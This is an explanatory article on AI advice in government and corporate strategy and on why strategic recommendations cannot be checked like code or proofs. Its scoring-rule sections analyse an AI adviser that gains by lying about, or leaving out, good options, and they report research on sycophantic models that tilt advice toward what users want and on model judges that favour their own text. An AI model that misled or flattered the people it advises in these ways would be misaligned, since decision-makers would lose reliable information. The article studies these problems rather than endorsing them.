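# AI advice in government, military and corporate strategy, and why it cannot be checked like code or proofs

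## How does advice differ from work that a computer can check?

AI advice is output from an artificial intelligence system that recommends, ranks or frames choices and takes effect only through a person's decision. For example, a minister might ask a system whether to raise a tax, or a company board might ask whether to buy a rival. Much of this advice now comes from large language models ("models" for short), which are trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Software that informs or recommends a choice but leaves the formal decision to a person is called a decision-support system, whether or not it contains a model.

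The same models also write programs, proofs and designs. These are artifacts, finished pieces of work that someone can examine apart from whoever made them. A computer can examine some artifacts using a checker, a mechanical procedure that confirms or rejects the claim that an output has a stated property. An artifact is checkable if a checker can confirm that it has such a property. A specification defines the property by stating precisely what an output must do or must never do.

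Suppose a ministry that pays a child benefit asks an AI system for a program to calculate each household's payment under the regulations. Once someone has put the regulations into precise form, a checker can confirm that the program follows them for every possible household. The ministry then asks the same system whether the benefit should go up next year. The memo it writes in reply may be excellent, but no checker can confirm that its recommendation is right.

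### From written rules to a checked program

The first half of the example closely resembles a real project. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for turning statutes into code and uses it to write out the whole French family benefits calculation. The rules fill 27 articles of the Social Security Code, plus various executive orders. The program counts the dependent children, sets a base amount from the household's income and location, adjusts it for shared custody or care by social services, then applies special rules near the age and income limits. The program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law.

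On the cases the team tried, the results agreed with the French state's official simulator. The simulator did not handle children in the care of social services, so the team read its source code and found that it had missed an exemption from the income cap for families with one child in the overseas territories. Researchers still use French benefit rules, and *DueList* (2026), a paper on automated logic solvers, takes a custody calculation and a set of housing-benefit income brackets from Catala programs as test problems.

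Merigoux and colleagues proved that the core steps of their compiler, which translates Catala into ordinary programming languages, preserve the meaning of the code. Nobody could prove that the Catala text matches the statute, because the statute is prose. For that part, the team had lawyers and programmers work through the law together, paragraph by paragraph. So when a ministry has a proof that its program matches the written rules, people have restated the rules in a formal language, and a checker has confirmed that the program obeys the restatement.

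The first step can introduce an error that the checker does not detect. In *Lean*, lecture notes on a widely used proof-checking language, Freer and Subramanian (2026) use the term "specification risk" for the possibility that a formal statement may differ from what its author meant. In a small test, the Catala team gave 18 French law students a passage of US tax law and its translation into code, with one comparison sign deliberately reversed. None of the students had programming experience, and they were new to the American tax code. After a question session, seven said they could certify that the code matched the law, but five of them had missed the error. The team found the results encouraging after a two-hour introduction.

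Only some law can be treated this way. Merigoux and colleagues limit it to "computational law", such as taxes, pensions and family benefits, where the categories are well defined and the text mostly leaves no room for judgement. A person often has to decide whether a real situation falls into a legal category. The ministry's program can compute the right payment for a child who lives with her father half the week, but a caseworker may have to establish the living arrangement.

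### Why checking is easier than finding

A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. It can be checked one step at a time, but finding it requires choosing the right steps from many possible sequences. With ten plausible moves at each of twenty points, there are 10²⁰ sequences. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* uses sudoku as an everyday example of this difference, since a puzzle that takes a long time to solve can be checked in moments.

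A small, trusted program can check the work of a large, untrusted one. In Lean, the part that checks proofs is called the kernel, and its standard version has about 8,000 lines of code. The kernel applies the same test to every proof, whether it comes from a mathematician or an unreliable AI system. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) traces this idea to "proof-carrying code" from 1997, in which an untrusted supplier delivers a program along with a proof that it meets the customer's safety policy. Under this arrangement, a ministry does not need to trust the AI system or the company that sold it.

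A proof can also cover more cases than anyone could try. Freer and Subramanian work through a toy program that reads a list of access rules, each marked "allow" or "deny", and must refuse access if "deny" appears anywhere. There are infinitely many possible lists. The proof needs two observations:

- If "deny" comes first, the program refuses at once.
- If the program refuses for some list, it still refuses after someone adds another rule at the front, because a new "deny" triggers refusal immediately and a new "allow" passes the decision on to the old list.

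Together these cover lists of every length. The ministry might want a similar guarantee that a household that fails the residency test never receives a payment, whatever its other circumstances.

Until recently, machine-checkable proofs were rare because they took so much labour to write. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, cites a 2005 estimate that putting one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook into checkable form took about 40 hours. Research papers are denser, so he assumes 20 times the effort per page and estimates 132,800 person-hours for a 166-page paper. That paper contains the solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents working in parallel found the proof in 88 hours, and another model then translated it into Lean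 and verified it in 17 hours. Cook's comparison exaggerates the saving, because it sets hours of human labour against hours on the clock and the amount of computing used is unknown, but there clearly is a saving. He expects security policies and financial contracts to be easier to verify than research mathematics. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, notes that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves because AI can generate it.

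A ministry that could not have paid for a proof of its benefits software in 2005 might reasonably ask for one now, but it would still have to read the specification carefully.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Checking a program against rules is one thing. Some researchers want to use the same method to control what AI systems do in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of proposals its name and a common structure with three parts:

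- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

The certificate may be a full proof or a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. Under the definition, the world model should also cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible. The specification should reflect society's view of acceptable risk, ideally reached through collective deliberation. The scale for verifiers has eleven levels, rising from no measured guarantee through improvised tests, standard test suites and automated searches for failures to proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues count only the top three levels as giving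 strong guarantees.

The benefit program hardly needs a world model, because its specification only relates inputs to outputs, such as the amount to pay a household with these children and this income. Whether to raise the benefit depends on outcomes, including how parents, employers and landlords would respond and what the money would have done elsewhere in the budget. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that no model of human behaviour is likely to be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest describing a range of possible behaviour and requiring the guarantee to hold across all of it. This acknowledges the uncertainty, but less can be proved as the range widens. If the ministry must allow for parents working more, less or the same after a rise, it can prove very little about employment.

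Errors in the world model also add up over time. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With up to a 1% chance of error each month, that minimum is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, over two years. Over ten years, a more natural period for judging a family policy, it is about 30%.

Writing the specification is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Forbidding only advice the system "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs, which is difficult when its inner workings are opaque. One of the paper's example applications is a medical agent whose specification is to "offer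 precise and effective treatment recommendations", an English phrase that no checker could use as it stands.

None of this rules out the framework for narrower jobs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose starting with products such as machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. In an earlier programme document, *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), Dalrymple conceded that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible, and proposed using such AI to produce specifications and certifiable solutions for particular tasks. How much protection this would give is disputed. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals speculative, but agree that it does not matter how an AI system arrived at a piece of code or a plan if the result passes a trustworthy independent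 check.

### Four groups of outputs

AI outputs differ in how and when anyone could find out whether they are right. The ministry's memo might contain all of the following kinds.

| Group | Claim in the memo | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable at once | The payment program follows the formal rules for every household | A checker running on a proof |
| Checkable by testing | The new online claim form works properly | Trial runs, which can find faults but seldom rule them out |
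| Checkable later | Claims will rise by about 5% within a year of the increase | Next year's figures, if the increase happens |
| Never fully checkable | Raising the benefit is better than spending the same money on childcare | Nothing settles it completely |

The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Ordinary code that has only been tested can sometimes be proved correct if someone does the work. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI system that rewrote a common compression library in Lean, got it to pass the existing tests and then proved it correct for every possible input. Other software is partly proved and partly tested. Amazon's Cedar, which decides who can access what, has a formal model in Lean alongside its production code. Engineers prove properties of the model, and 100 million automated tests a night compare it with the production code. According to Freer and Subramanian,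 the model exposed four bugs that testing had missed.

If the minister decides against the increase, nobody will ever observe how many claims it would have produced, so that forecast belongs in the last group. A forecast expressed as a probability is also hard to judge alone, because an event given a 70% chance may still not happen. A fair assessment needs a run of forecasts and a scoring rule, a formula that scores a forecaster based on the stated probability and what then happened.

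A program can verify the cost arithmetic in even the last claim in the table, and next year's data may bear on some of the predicted effects. But the ministry can spend the money only one way, so it will not see what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Missing data is not the only problem, because the ministry must also decide how much a reduction in child poverty is worth against an increase in parents' employment. Bloomfield and Rushby name strategy for real-world situations among the areas with no reliable means of analysis. They suggest that the only automated check on such a strategy's plausibility, before anyone commits to it, may be a second, different AI system, which may well be worth having but provides only a second opinion.

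A valid certificate for the payment program therefore gives the minister no grounds for trusting the recommendation a few pages later, even though the same model wrote both. How much this matters depends on the recommendation's strategic influence, which is the difference that AI output makes to a consequential decision, compared with what people would have decided without it. If ministers read AI memos and then do what they had already intended, the memos have little strategic influence, however many there are. But if the memos change budgets or military plans, much of AI's effect on the world comes through outputs that no proof covers. Assessing the problem therefore requires knowing how much strategic influence passes through advisory channels, the regular routes by which AI advice reaches people with power to decide, and whether that influence is growing faster than the supply of checkable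 work.

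## Why can no checker confirm that a strategic recommendation is right?

Suppose a neighbouring country has moved troops up to the border, and a foreign minister who wants them withdrawn can either offer talks through a mediator or send an ultimatum. An AI adviser estimates that the chance of a withdrawal within a month is 60% with talks and 5% with an ultimatum, so it recommends talks. A checker can confirm that 60% is more than 5%, but not that either estimate is right or that a withdrawal within a month is what the minister should want.

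Economists and computer scientists were studying this kind of advice long before ministers could consult an AI model. Most of them had human experts in mind, but their mathematics applies to any adviser that responds to how it is scored.

### Only the chosen option has an outcome

In one common scoring rule, the loss is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance has a loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If the forecaster believes the chance is q but says p, the expected loss is

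q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating an honest belief. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The first term measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest for an even chance and close to zero for events that almost always or almost never happen. A weather forecaster cannot change this term, because the forecast does not affect the weather.

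The minister's adviser can reduce the adviser's own expected loss by talking the minister out of a good option. If the adviser is honest, the minister chooses A, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose the adviser instead calls A hopeless and gives B its true 5%. The minister then chooses B, which very probably fails, as the adviser forecast, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, about 80% lower. Nobody scores the false statement about A, because nobody sees what A would have done. The adviser has no interest in the border either way, so the incentive to lie comes entirely from the scoring.

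Competition between experts does not automatically fix this. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option, the client acts on the final forecasts, and bets on the other options are void. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If the trader reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader scores zero because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the trader considers the worse project, and the trader expects to score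 2/9 for improving the solar forecast.

According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm had shown in 2010 that if the client picks an option by a fixed rule with no element of chance, no scoring rule makes it strictly best for an expert to report honestly on every option. They also found a partial solution for cases where there are only two outcomes, good and bad, and the client picks the option most likely to turn out well. A suitable scoring rule can then lead the expert to name the best option and state its chances truthfully, though the expert's forecasts for the rejected options may still be false.

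### Giving the adviser a share in the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when there are more than two possible outcomes, every rule that gives the adviser no reason to mislead is a way of giving or selling the adviser shares in the client's project.

In the border crisis, suppose a withdrawal is worth 1 and a failure 0. One of these rules asks the adviser to predict the average value m of the option it recommends, then pays it my − m²/2, where y is the value that results. This is like buying m shares for a total of m²/2, with each share paying 1 if the troops leave. An adviser who honestly predicts 0.6 for A and 0.05 for B earns 0.18 on average by recommending A and 0.00125 by recommending B. Exaggerating A's chances to 0.9 lowers the average payment for recommending A to 0.135.

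So there is a scoring rule under which the adviser recommends A. However, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that rules of this kind can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and how good it is on average. The minister may badly want to know the chance that the talks end in war, but any additional reward for accuracy on that point would give the adviser a reason to favour options with predictable results. If the best option could end in ten equally likely ways and another led to certain disaster, an adviser scored by the ordinary quadratic rule would expect 0.1 for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the disastrous one.

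The payment formula assumes that the client always follows the recommendation and can afterwards value the result on a single scale, and that the adviser cares only about the payment. A company comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, since it can pay a consultant in shares, but a state has no share price. When there are several advisers, none of them may profit if the project fails, so a ministry could not pay a critic more because the plan went wrong. An AI system has no use for a fee, but a developer could use the same formula as a reward in training. The developer would need a large collection of past decisions whose results somebody had already valued.

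### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues describe a way to get honest forecasts for every option, including the ones the client will probably reject. It requires the client to choose at random some of the time. For example, the minister might take the option with the better forecast with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01, then divide the adviser's loss by the probability of whichever option came up. The minister rarely tests the less promising option, but when it comes up, the loss on that forecast is multiplied by 100. On average, the adviser faces the full loss on both forecasts. An honest adviser expects a loss of 0.24 on A and 0.0475 on the other option, for a total of 0.2875. Calling A hopeless raises the expected loss on A to 0.6 and the total to 0.6475, so the adviser no longer gains by lying.

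The paper compares this with a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant might pick any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be picked, students have no reason to neglect any part of the course.

Chen and colleagues proved that in a decision market every option must have some chance of selection, although the chance can be as small as the client likes. They concede that a promise to take a bad option now and then may not be credible, and in a border crisis it plainly is not. The minister would have to draw lots and, one time in a hundred, send an ultimatum that everyone expected to fail. A government that drew the ultimatum would have every reason to ignore the draw, and an adviser who foresaw this would again have an incentive to lie. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) makes the more general point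 that states cannot reasonably rely on beta-testing during crises or delicate negotiations. Random choice suits small, frequent and reversible decisions, such as which reminder letter to send to taxpayers.

Other schemes avoid the lottery. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on observable stand-ins for the consequences of each option, so that their scores don't depend on what the client decides. A company choosing between wind and solar could ask for forecasts of wind speed and sunshine, which it can measure whichever plant it builds. A stand-in for the consequences of an ultimatum that nobody sent is harder to think of.

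*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) sets two or more advisers against each other in a zero-sum contest. With two advisers, each one's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's, and the client acts on the most favourable forecast for each option. If one adviser calls option A hopeless and the other correctly gives it a 60% chance, the client chooses A, and the first adviser expects to lose by 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. Steering the client towards a predictable option gains an adviser nothing, because it improves both scores equally. But an adviser who lies about A loses only because its rival knows the truth, so the contest cannot expose a mistake that both advisers share.

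A ministry might ask the more modest question of whether its AI system is better informed than its officials. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a government that acts, an opposition that says what it would have done, and an outside observer who sees only the results of the government's actions. If both sides simply give their best judgement, the observer cannot tell from the record whether the opposition's choices would have led to better results.

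The observer can do more by setting a test that both sides try to win. Babichenko considers tests that score each round and compare the averages. Some test of this kind identifies the better-informed side in the long run if both sides choose at the same time, but no such test works in general if one side reacts to the other. Even then, one can still work when the choice is whether to accept or reject a risky project and the adviser speaks first.

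Scoring tests that identify the better-informed side can reduce welfare, because a government trying to look well informed makes different choices from one trying to do well. With two options, no such test can guarantee more than half of the best achievable welfare, which the government could get by tossing a coin.

### Listing the options and defining success

The theory so far assumes that the minister can write down the options and recognise success. Pozniak and Sania argue that in foreign policy the minister can often do neither. They describe three difficulties, which they call representation, inference and specification.

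Representation is the problem of describing the situation mathematically at all. A board game such as *Diplomacy* has a fixed map and set of moves, but a real negotiator can propose a new treaty, combine a border settlement with a trade deal, or dissolve the institution that enforces the rules. Option A in the example was one line, "offer talks through a mediator", but there are hundreds of possible offers, mediators and timetables, and each combination has its own chance of success. Reducing all this to a multiple-choice question can be useful for testing a narrow skill, but Pozniak and Sania warn against taking the result as evidence of diplomatic judgement.

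Inference means working out what is true from unreliable information. The minister does not know whether the neighbour intends to invade or is bluffing, and if it is bluffing, its government will be working hard to make the threat look real. Medical researchers also work with noisy data, but the noise does not come from an opponent trying to mislead them. In a crisis, the other side may falsify the evidence behind the adviser's 60% estimate and hide its intentions for years afterwards, so even then an evaluator will have trouble telling whether the estimate was reasonable.

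Specification is the problem of defining success. A government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and re-election all at once, and parliament may refuse to ratify whatever the minister agrees to. If the minister concedes a fishing zone and the troops then leave, the coastguard and the finance ministry may disagree about whether the policy worked. Pozniak and Sania say that defining success is partly a political act. They would rather reward AI systems for bringing out trade-offs and preserving uncertainty than for producing a single answer.

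These difficulties would also hinder anyone trying to write the world model and safety specification that guaranteed safe AI requires. Corporate strategy is somewhat easier on the third point, because a company can at least use its market value as a measure, though its competitors also conceal their plans. Pozniak and Sania found only 12 papers among nearly 80,000 that tested AI directly on statecraft or on a game standing in for it. They propose breaking the work into smaller tasks and testing each one separately.

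Where no event settles whether advice was good, a ministry can appoint a judge, and the cheapest judge is another model. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, examines what happens when the adviser's own memo can sway the verdict on it. The memo ought to influence the minister's decision, but it must not "write its own answer key". Della Penna proves that honest advice survives if

γ > D + 2Lε

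Here γ is what the adviser gains from being honest when it cannot influence the judge, and D is its private stake in the decision. L is the most its reward can vary with the verdict, and ε is the most its report can change the probability of any verdict.

Suppose γ is 10, D is 4 and L is 20. If ε is 0.1, the right-hand side is 8 and the guarantee of honesty holds. If ε is 0.2, the right-hand side is 12 and the guarantee fails. The ministry can restore it by tripling all the rewards, which raises γ to 30 and the right-hand side to 28. If ε is 0.3, no increase is enough, because 2Lε alone is larger than γ and both grow in proportion to the rewards. Larger rewards can outweigh a private stake, but they cannot compensate for a judge that the adviser can sway too easily. This danger is practical, since Della Penna points to research in which model judges favoured text they recognised as their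 own. A judge that the adviser could not sway would still have to know what good foreign policy looks like.

### True statements and missing options

A memo can also mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, the adviser might report that economic sanctions, which have a 20% chance of working, are more promising than the ultimatum, which has a 5% chance. It might cite accurate sources for every historical precedent but leave out mediation, which has a 60% chance. A checker could confirm every citation and calculation, and the minister would still choose sanctions over mediation.

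To catch the omission, a checker would need a complete list of the options, and the representation problem means there is no such list. It could compare the memo with a standard list, such as mediation, sanctions and force, which would help in routine cases but be least useful when the best option is one nobody has tried. The same problem applies to facts. An adviser could describe only the six of fifty relevant precedents in which sanctions worked, and each description would pass a fact-check.

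An adviser that knows its reader can tailor what it leaves out, and an AI adviser may learn a good deal about a minister's preferences from the wording of their questions alone. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, model firms and political campaigners that use personal data to decide what to reveal to each customer or voter. They show that the audience can gain as well as the sender, because a tailored message may contain what that person most needs to know. The effect depends partly on the level of competition and on whether people are wary of the data collection.

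### Talk that nobody can verify

What an adviser reveals depends on whether the reader can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into two approaches. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began the first in 1981, with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. The second deals with claims that nobody can verify, which economists call cheap talk.

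Owners of verifiable information tend to disclose it even when they would prefer not to. Suppose machines have reliability grades from 1 to 10, and each seller can show or hide a certificate of its machine's grade. If buyers assumed that a seller who showed no certificate had an average machine, every seller with a grade of 6 or more would show one. The remaining machines would then average 3, so sellers with grades 4 and 5 would show theirs too. This continues until only the seller with the worst machine has nothing to gain from disclosure, so buyers can infer that a seller who shows no certificate has a grade of 1.

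A machine-checkable proof works like one of these certificates. The supplier of a benefits program can avoid mentioning that it has no proof of correctness, but it cannot fake one, and a ministry that knows such proofs are obtainable can treat a missing proof as bad news. The ministry cannot do this with a strategy memo, because it cannot verify the central claims and does not know what else the adviser could have disclosed. For example, a minister who has never thought of mediation will not notice that a memo leaves it out.

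*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard analysis of cheap talk. In its model, an informed adviser sends a message to someone who then acts, and the two have slightly different preferences. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in equilibrium, the adviser divides the possible states of the world into ranges and in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem.

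Suppose the minister must decide what share of the army's reserves to call up. The best share, x, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the adviser knows it. The minister's loss is the square of the distance between the share called up and x. The adviser's loss is the square of the distance between the share called up and x + b, the adviser's preferred share, where b is a small bias towards calling up more.

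If the minister took every figure at face value, the adviser would add b to it. A minister who expected this would subtract b, the adviser would add more, and exact figures would stop being informative. Rough statements can still be informative, because moving from "a moderate call-up" to "a large call-up" would often lead to a larger call-up than even the adviser wants. The minister responds to each statement by choosing the middle of the range it covers. At the boundary between two ranges, the adviser must be indifferent between the two statements. With squared losses, this makes each range exactly 4b longer than the one below it.

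If there are N ranges and the lowest has length d, the lengths add up to Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d has to be positive, the number of distinguishable messages is at most the largest N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can use at most three. The cut points are near 0.13 and 0.47. If the best share is 50%, the adviser can say only "large", which covers everything from 47% upwards, and the minister calls up 73%. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages, while a bias of 0.25 or more would allow only one, so the adviser would convey nothing.

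Even a small disagreement causes the minister a surprisingly large loss, averaging about 0.016 with three messages. If the minister let the adviser decide, the adviser would always call up 5 percentage points too many, for a loss of 0.0025. In this model, an adviser with a small bias does less harm by making the decision than by advising on it. This supports handing over the decision only if the minister can be sure that the bias is small.

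*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI system that knows more than its user and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. This objective rewards tilting advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who do not notice the tilt mistake flattery for information, and their factual beliefs drift towards their politics. Users who do notice can correct for the tilt because it is predictable, but they still learn less, because the system's messages depend less on the facts. For example, a minister who knows that the system tends to reassure can allow for that, but cannot recover the detail it left out.

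In their model, the distortion is worst when what a person wants to be true differs from what they expect. A minister who hopes a neighbouring country is bluffing but fears it is not would get more distorted advice than one who hopes and believes it is. People who are already well informed get better advice.

It is unclear how much of this happens in practice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran an experiment with 1,500 participants in 30 decision settings. The model was measurably sycophantic, meaning that it adjusted its answers to what the user seemed to want. It used flattering language and offered more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, its advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average. Most of the experts they surveyed had not predicted this. The information in the advice generally outweighed the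 flattery, though making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect. The experiment supports Egorov and Sonin on the tilt towards the user's leaning, but suggests that ordinary users still learn something from tilted advice.

### Are human advisers any better?

All of these problems exist without AI. A general can call a peace offer hopeless, a consultant can leave out the cheapest option, and Sobel and Crawford's adviser might be any official with a slightly different idea of the national interest. A single memo from an AI system may be no harder to check than one from a senior civil servant. It may be easier in one respect, because a tester can ask a model the same question a thousand times and change one detail each time, whereas a general would remember the previous conversation. Egorov and Sonin show that varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately can reveal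 how strongly the advice responds to the facts, even when the tester cannot change the facts.

When governments judge human advice, they rely on what they know about the people who give it. Ministers know roughly what the defence staff and the finance ministry each want, they can listen to both, and they may remember who was wrong last time. These habits work less well when the adviser is a model.

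One reason is that a model can write memos for thousands of officials in a day, and the number of experienced people who could read them sceptically does not grow to match. Readers may also start out less suspicious of AI advice than of human advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody before deciding. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups, so the higher ratings did not give the chatbots more influence over this choice.

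Another reason is that many institutions use the same few models. If three independent advisers are each wrong one time in five, all three will be wrong together less than 1% of the time. If all three have asked the same model, they could be wrong together close to 20% of the time. A cabinet that hears the same recommendation from the foreign, defence and finance ministries may then mistake one model's answer for three independent judgments. Pozniak and Sania warn of correlated failures across ministries, and across allied countries that buy from the same suppliers. They also note that developers keep updating their models, so a two-year forecasting record may belong to a model the ministry no longer uses.

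Nobody knows precisely what an AI system is aiming at, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. An official's motives are partly visible in their career, department and salary, and the government can change some of those motives. A model's tendencies come from training, and its developers have no reliable way to determine what they are. In Sobel and Crawford's model, the minister knows the size and direction of b, and so can work out what "large" means. With an AI adviser, the minister may not know whether b is positive or negative.

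## Where do governments and companies already take strategic advice from AI systems?

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses AI chatbots, particularly Anthropic's Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unsorted ideas and asks it to organize them and add two or three more. Then he thinks about the reply and tries again, usually for four or five rounds.

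*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, published in April 2026 by the German and Swiss research group AlgorithmWatch, compares this interview with an official reply. The group had used freedom-of-information law to request the prompts Wildberger wrote in his official capacity, and his ministry answered that he had not so far used AI chatbots as minister. Both statements can be true only if Wildberger is not acting as minister when he uses a chatbot to organise his thoughts. AlgorithmWatch finds that hard to accept, since those thoughts shape what the ministry does.

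Wildberger routinely uses AI to put his ideas in order, which is close to drafting, and to supply two or three more, which is advice. Most of the documented uses are a similar mixture, and public accounts often don't separate the two.

A summary is easier to check than a recommendation. If an official asks a model to shorten a 90-page report on childcare, the summary can still steer the minister by leaving a proposal out, but a sceptical reader can find the omission by comparing it with the report. If the official asks which proposal to adopt, the reader has no original to compare the answer with.

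### Ministers and their officials

Ulf Kristersson, as Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. He would ask what others had done, and whether the government should think the complete opposite. These questions seek advice on what to do, though asking for the opposite view is a sensible precaution because an AI system's answers may lean towards what the user already thinks.

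Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an unnamed AI tool on a planned law, the "active pension", and was astonished by what it offered, including specific wording. His government had already decided on the policy, so he was mostly using the tool for drafting. In Lithuania, a study by the public broadcaster LRT found evidence of ministers using chatbots to structure their ideas and organise information.

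The United Kingdom's government built its own chatbot, Redbox. Officials could upload documents and ask it to summarise them or present the information as a Cabinet note. In early 2025 it had more than 1,000 users in two departments, according to the Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*. By that summer, AlgorithmWatch reports, it had over 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about five each.

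By October 2025 the government was winding Redbox down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free to many departments. The Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice had agreed a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise. The end of Redbox is therefore weak evidence about demand for this kind of help.

Redbox was mainly a tool for reading and summarising documents. In a demonstration at a civil service event in 2024, it analysed a document about problems with the electricity grid and summarised ideas for improvement from a report by Ofgem, the energy regulator. An official could easily go on to ask it which idea is best. The Institute for Government reports that policy staff increasingly use models to bring evidence together and to suggest an intervention.

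The UK government's Consult tool groups the responses to public consultations, while Parlex helps the teams behind a bill plan how to manage it in Parliament. Singapore's Pair Chat helps officials with emails, research and ideas. Ideathon, another Singaporean government tool, is specifically for generating ideas and lets users adjust how creative its answers are.

The Institute for Government broadly favours these uses. It compares checking a model's draft to checking another official's work, and considers the benefits too large to ignore. Its main worry about advice is that a model's draft may give some political principles more weight than others without anyone noticing. For example, a draft on hospital reform might put cost ahead of equal access. If the official who edits it misses this, the minister receives a recommendation based on a priority that nobody in government chose.

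Switzerland has tested a chatbot called GovGPT, built on Meta's openly available Llama model. AlgorithmWatch found repeated mentions of it in the Swiss press but none on official government websites. A 2025 newspaper headline described it as a secret project that had been running for five months. In Germany, Baden-Württemberg has a system called F13 and Hamburg has one called LLMoin. All three systems offer research and summaries, but the descriptions of them don't show how often users ask them what to do.

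### What British officials told the New Statesman

In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) reports for the New Statesman on dozens of interviews with current and former British officials, advisers, technologists and MPs. Most spoke anonymously, so readers can't easily check their accounts.

Much of what they described is drafting. Models write emails between officials, summarise ministers' briefings and compose speeches for the House of Commons. Text from a model has entered an act of parliament, and the officials involved decided not to publicise this. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, recalled listening to three hours of speeches full of the same stock phrases, including "I rise to speak", an expression from the US Congress.

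A few examples come closer to strategy. Officials used AI to analyse departments' bids for public money in the June 2025 Spending Review. The Bank of England uses machine learning to inform its decisions on interest rates. A supplier told Dunn that the government uses his firm's products to analyse new education and defence policies.

Dunn concludes that foreign software now helps decide how much Britain spends on housing, schools, hospitals and border control. That may be right, but analysing a bid could mean anything from checking its arithmetic to ranking it against the others. The article names no department whose funding changed because of the analysis.

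The linguist Emily Bender told Dunn that reading and writing are themselves forms of thinking, so an official who hands them to a model hands over some of the thinking too. That is a reason to doubt that drafting can be separated from advice. Simon Case, a former head of the civil service, saw no reason to resist a technology that could save vast amounts of time in writing legislation. Both could be right about different documents, because putting a settled policy into legal language leaves less to decide than writing a briefing on whether to have the policy.

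Interviewees also described a change in who controls the advice that reaches ministers. One former senior civil servant recalled that in the 1990s ministers were "prisoners of their officials", who handled every document and phone call. In 2020, a new data science team in Downing Street began to inform ministers directly, and its figures could contradict a department's most senior official in front of the prime minister.

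Any minister can similarly use a chatbot to get advice without going through the department. The Institute for Government expects some ministers to use it to ask officials better questions, and others to pick up superficial talking points and become attached to them. In either case, officials may not know what the minister has already read.

### The UAE's cabinet advisers

In September 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisers. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, they analyse the policies, laws and programmes that come before the cabinet, assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each, and present recommendations. They will also work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions.

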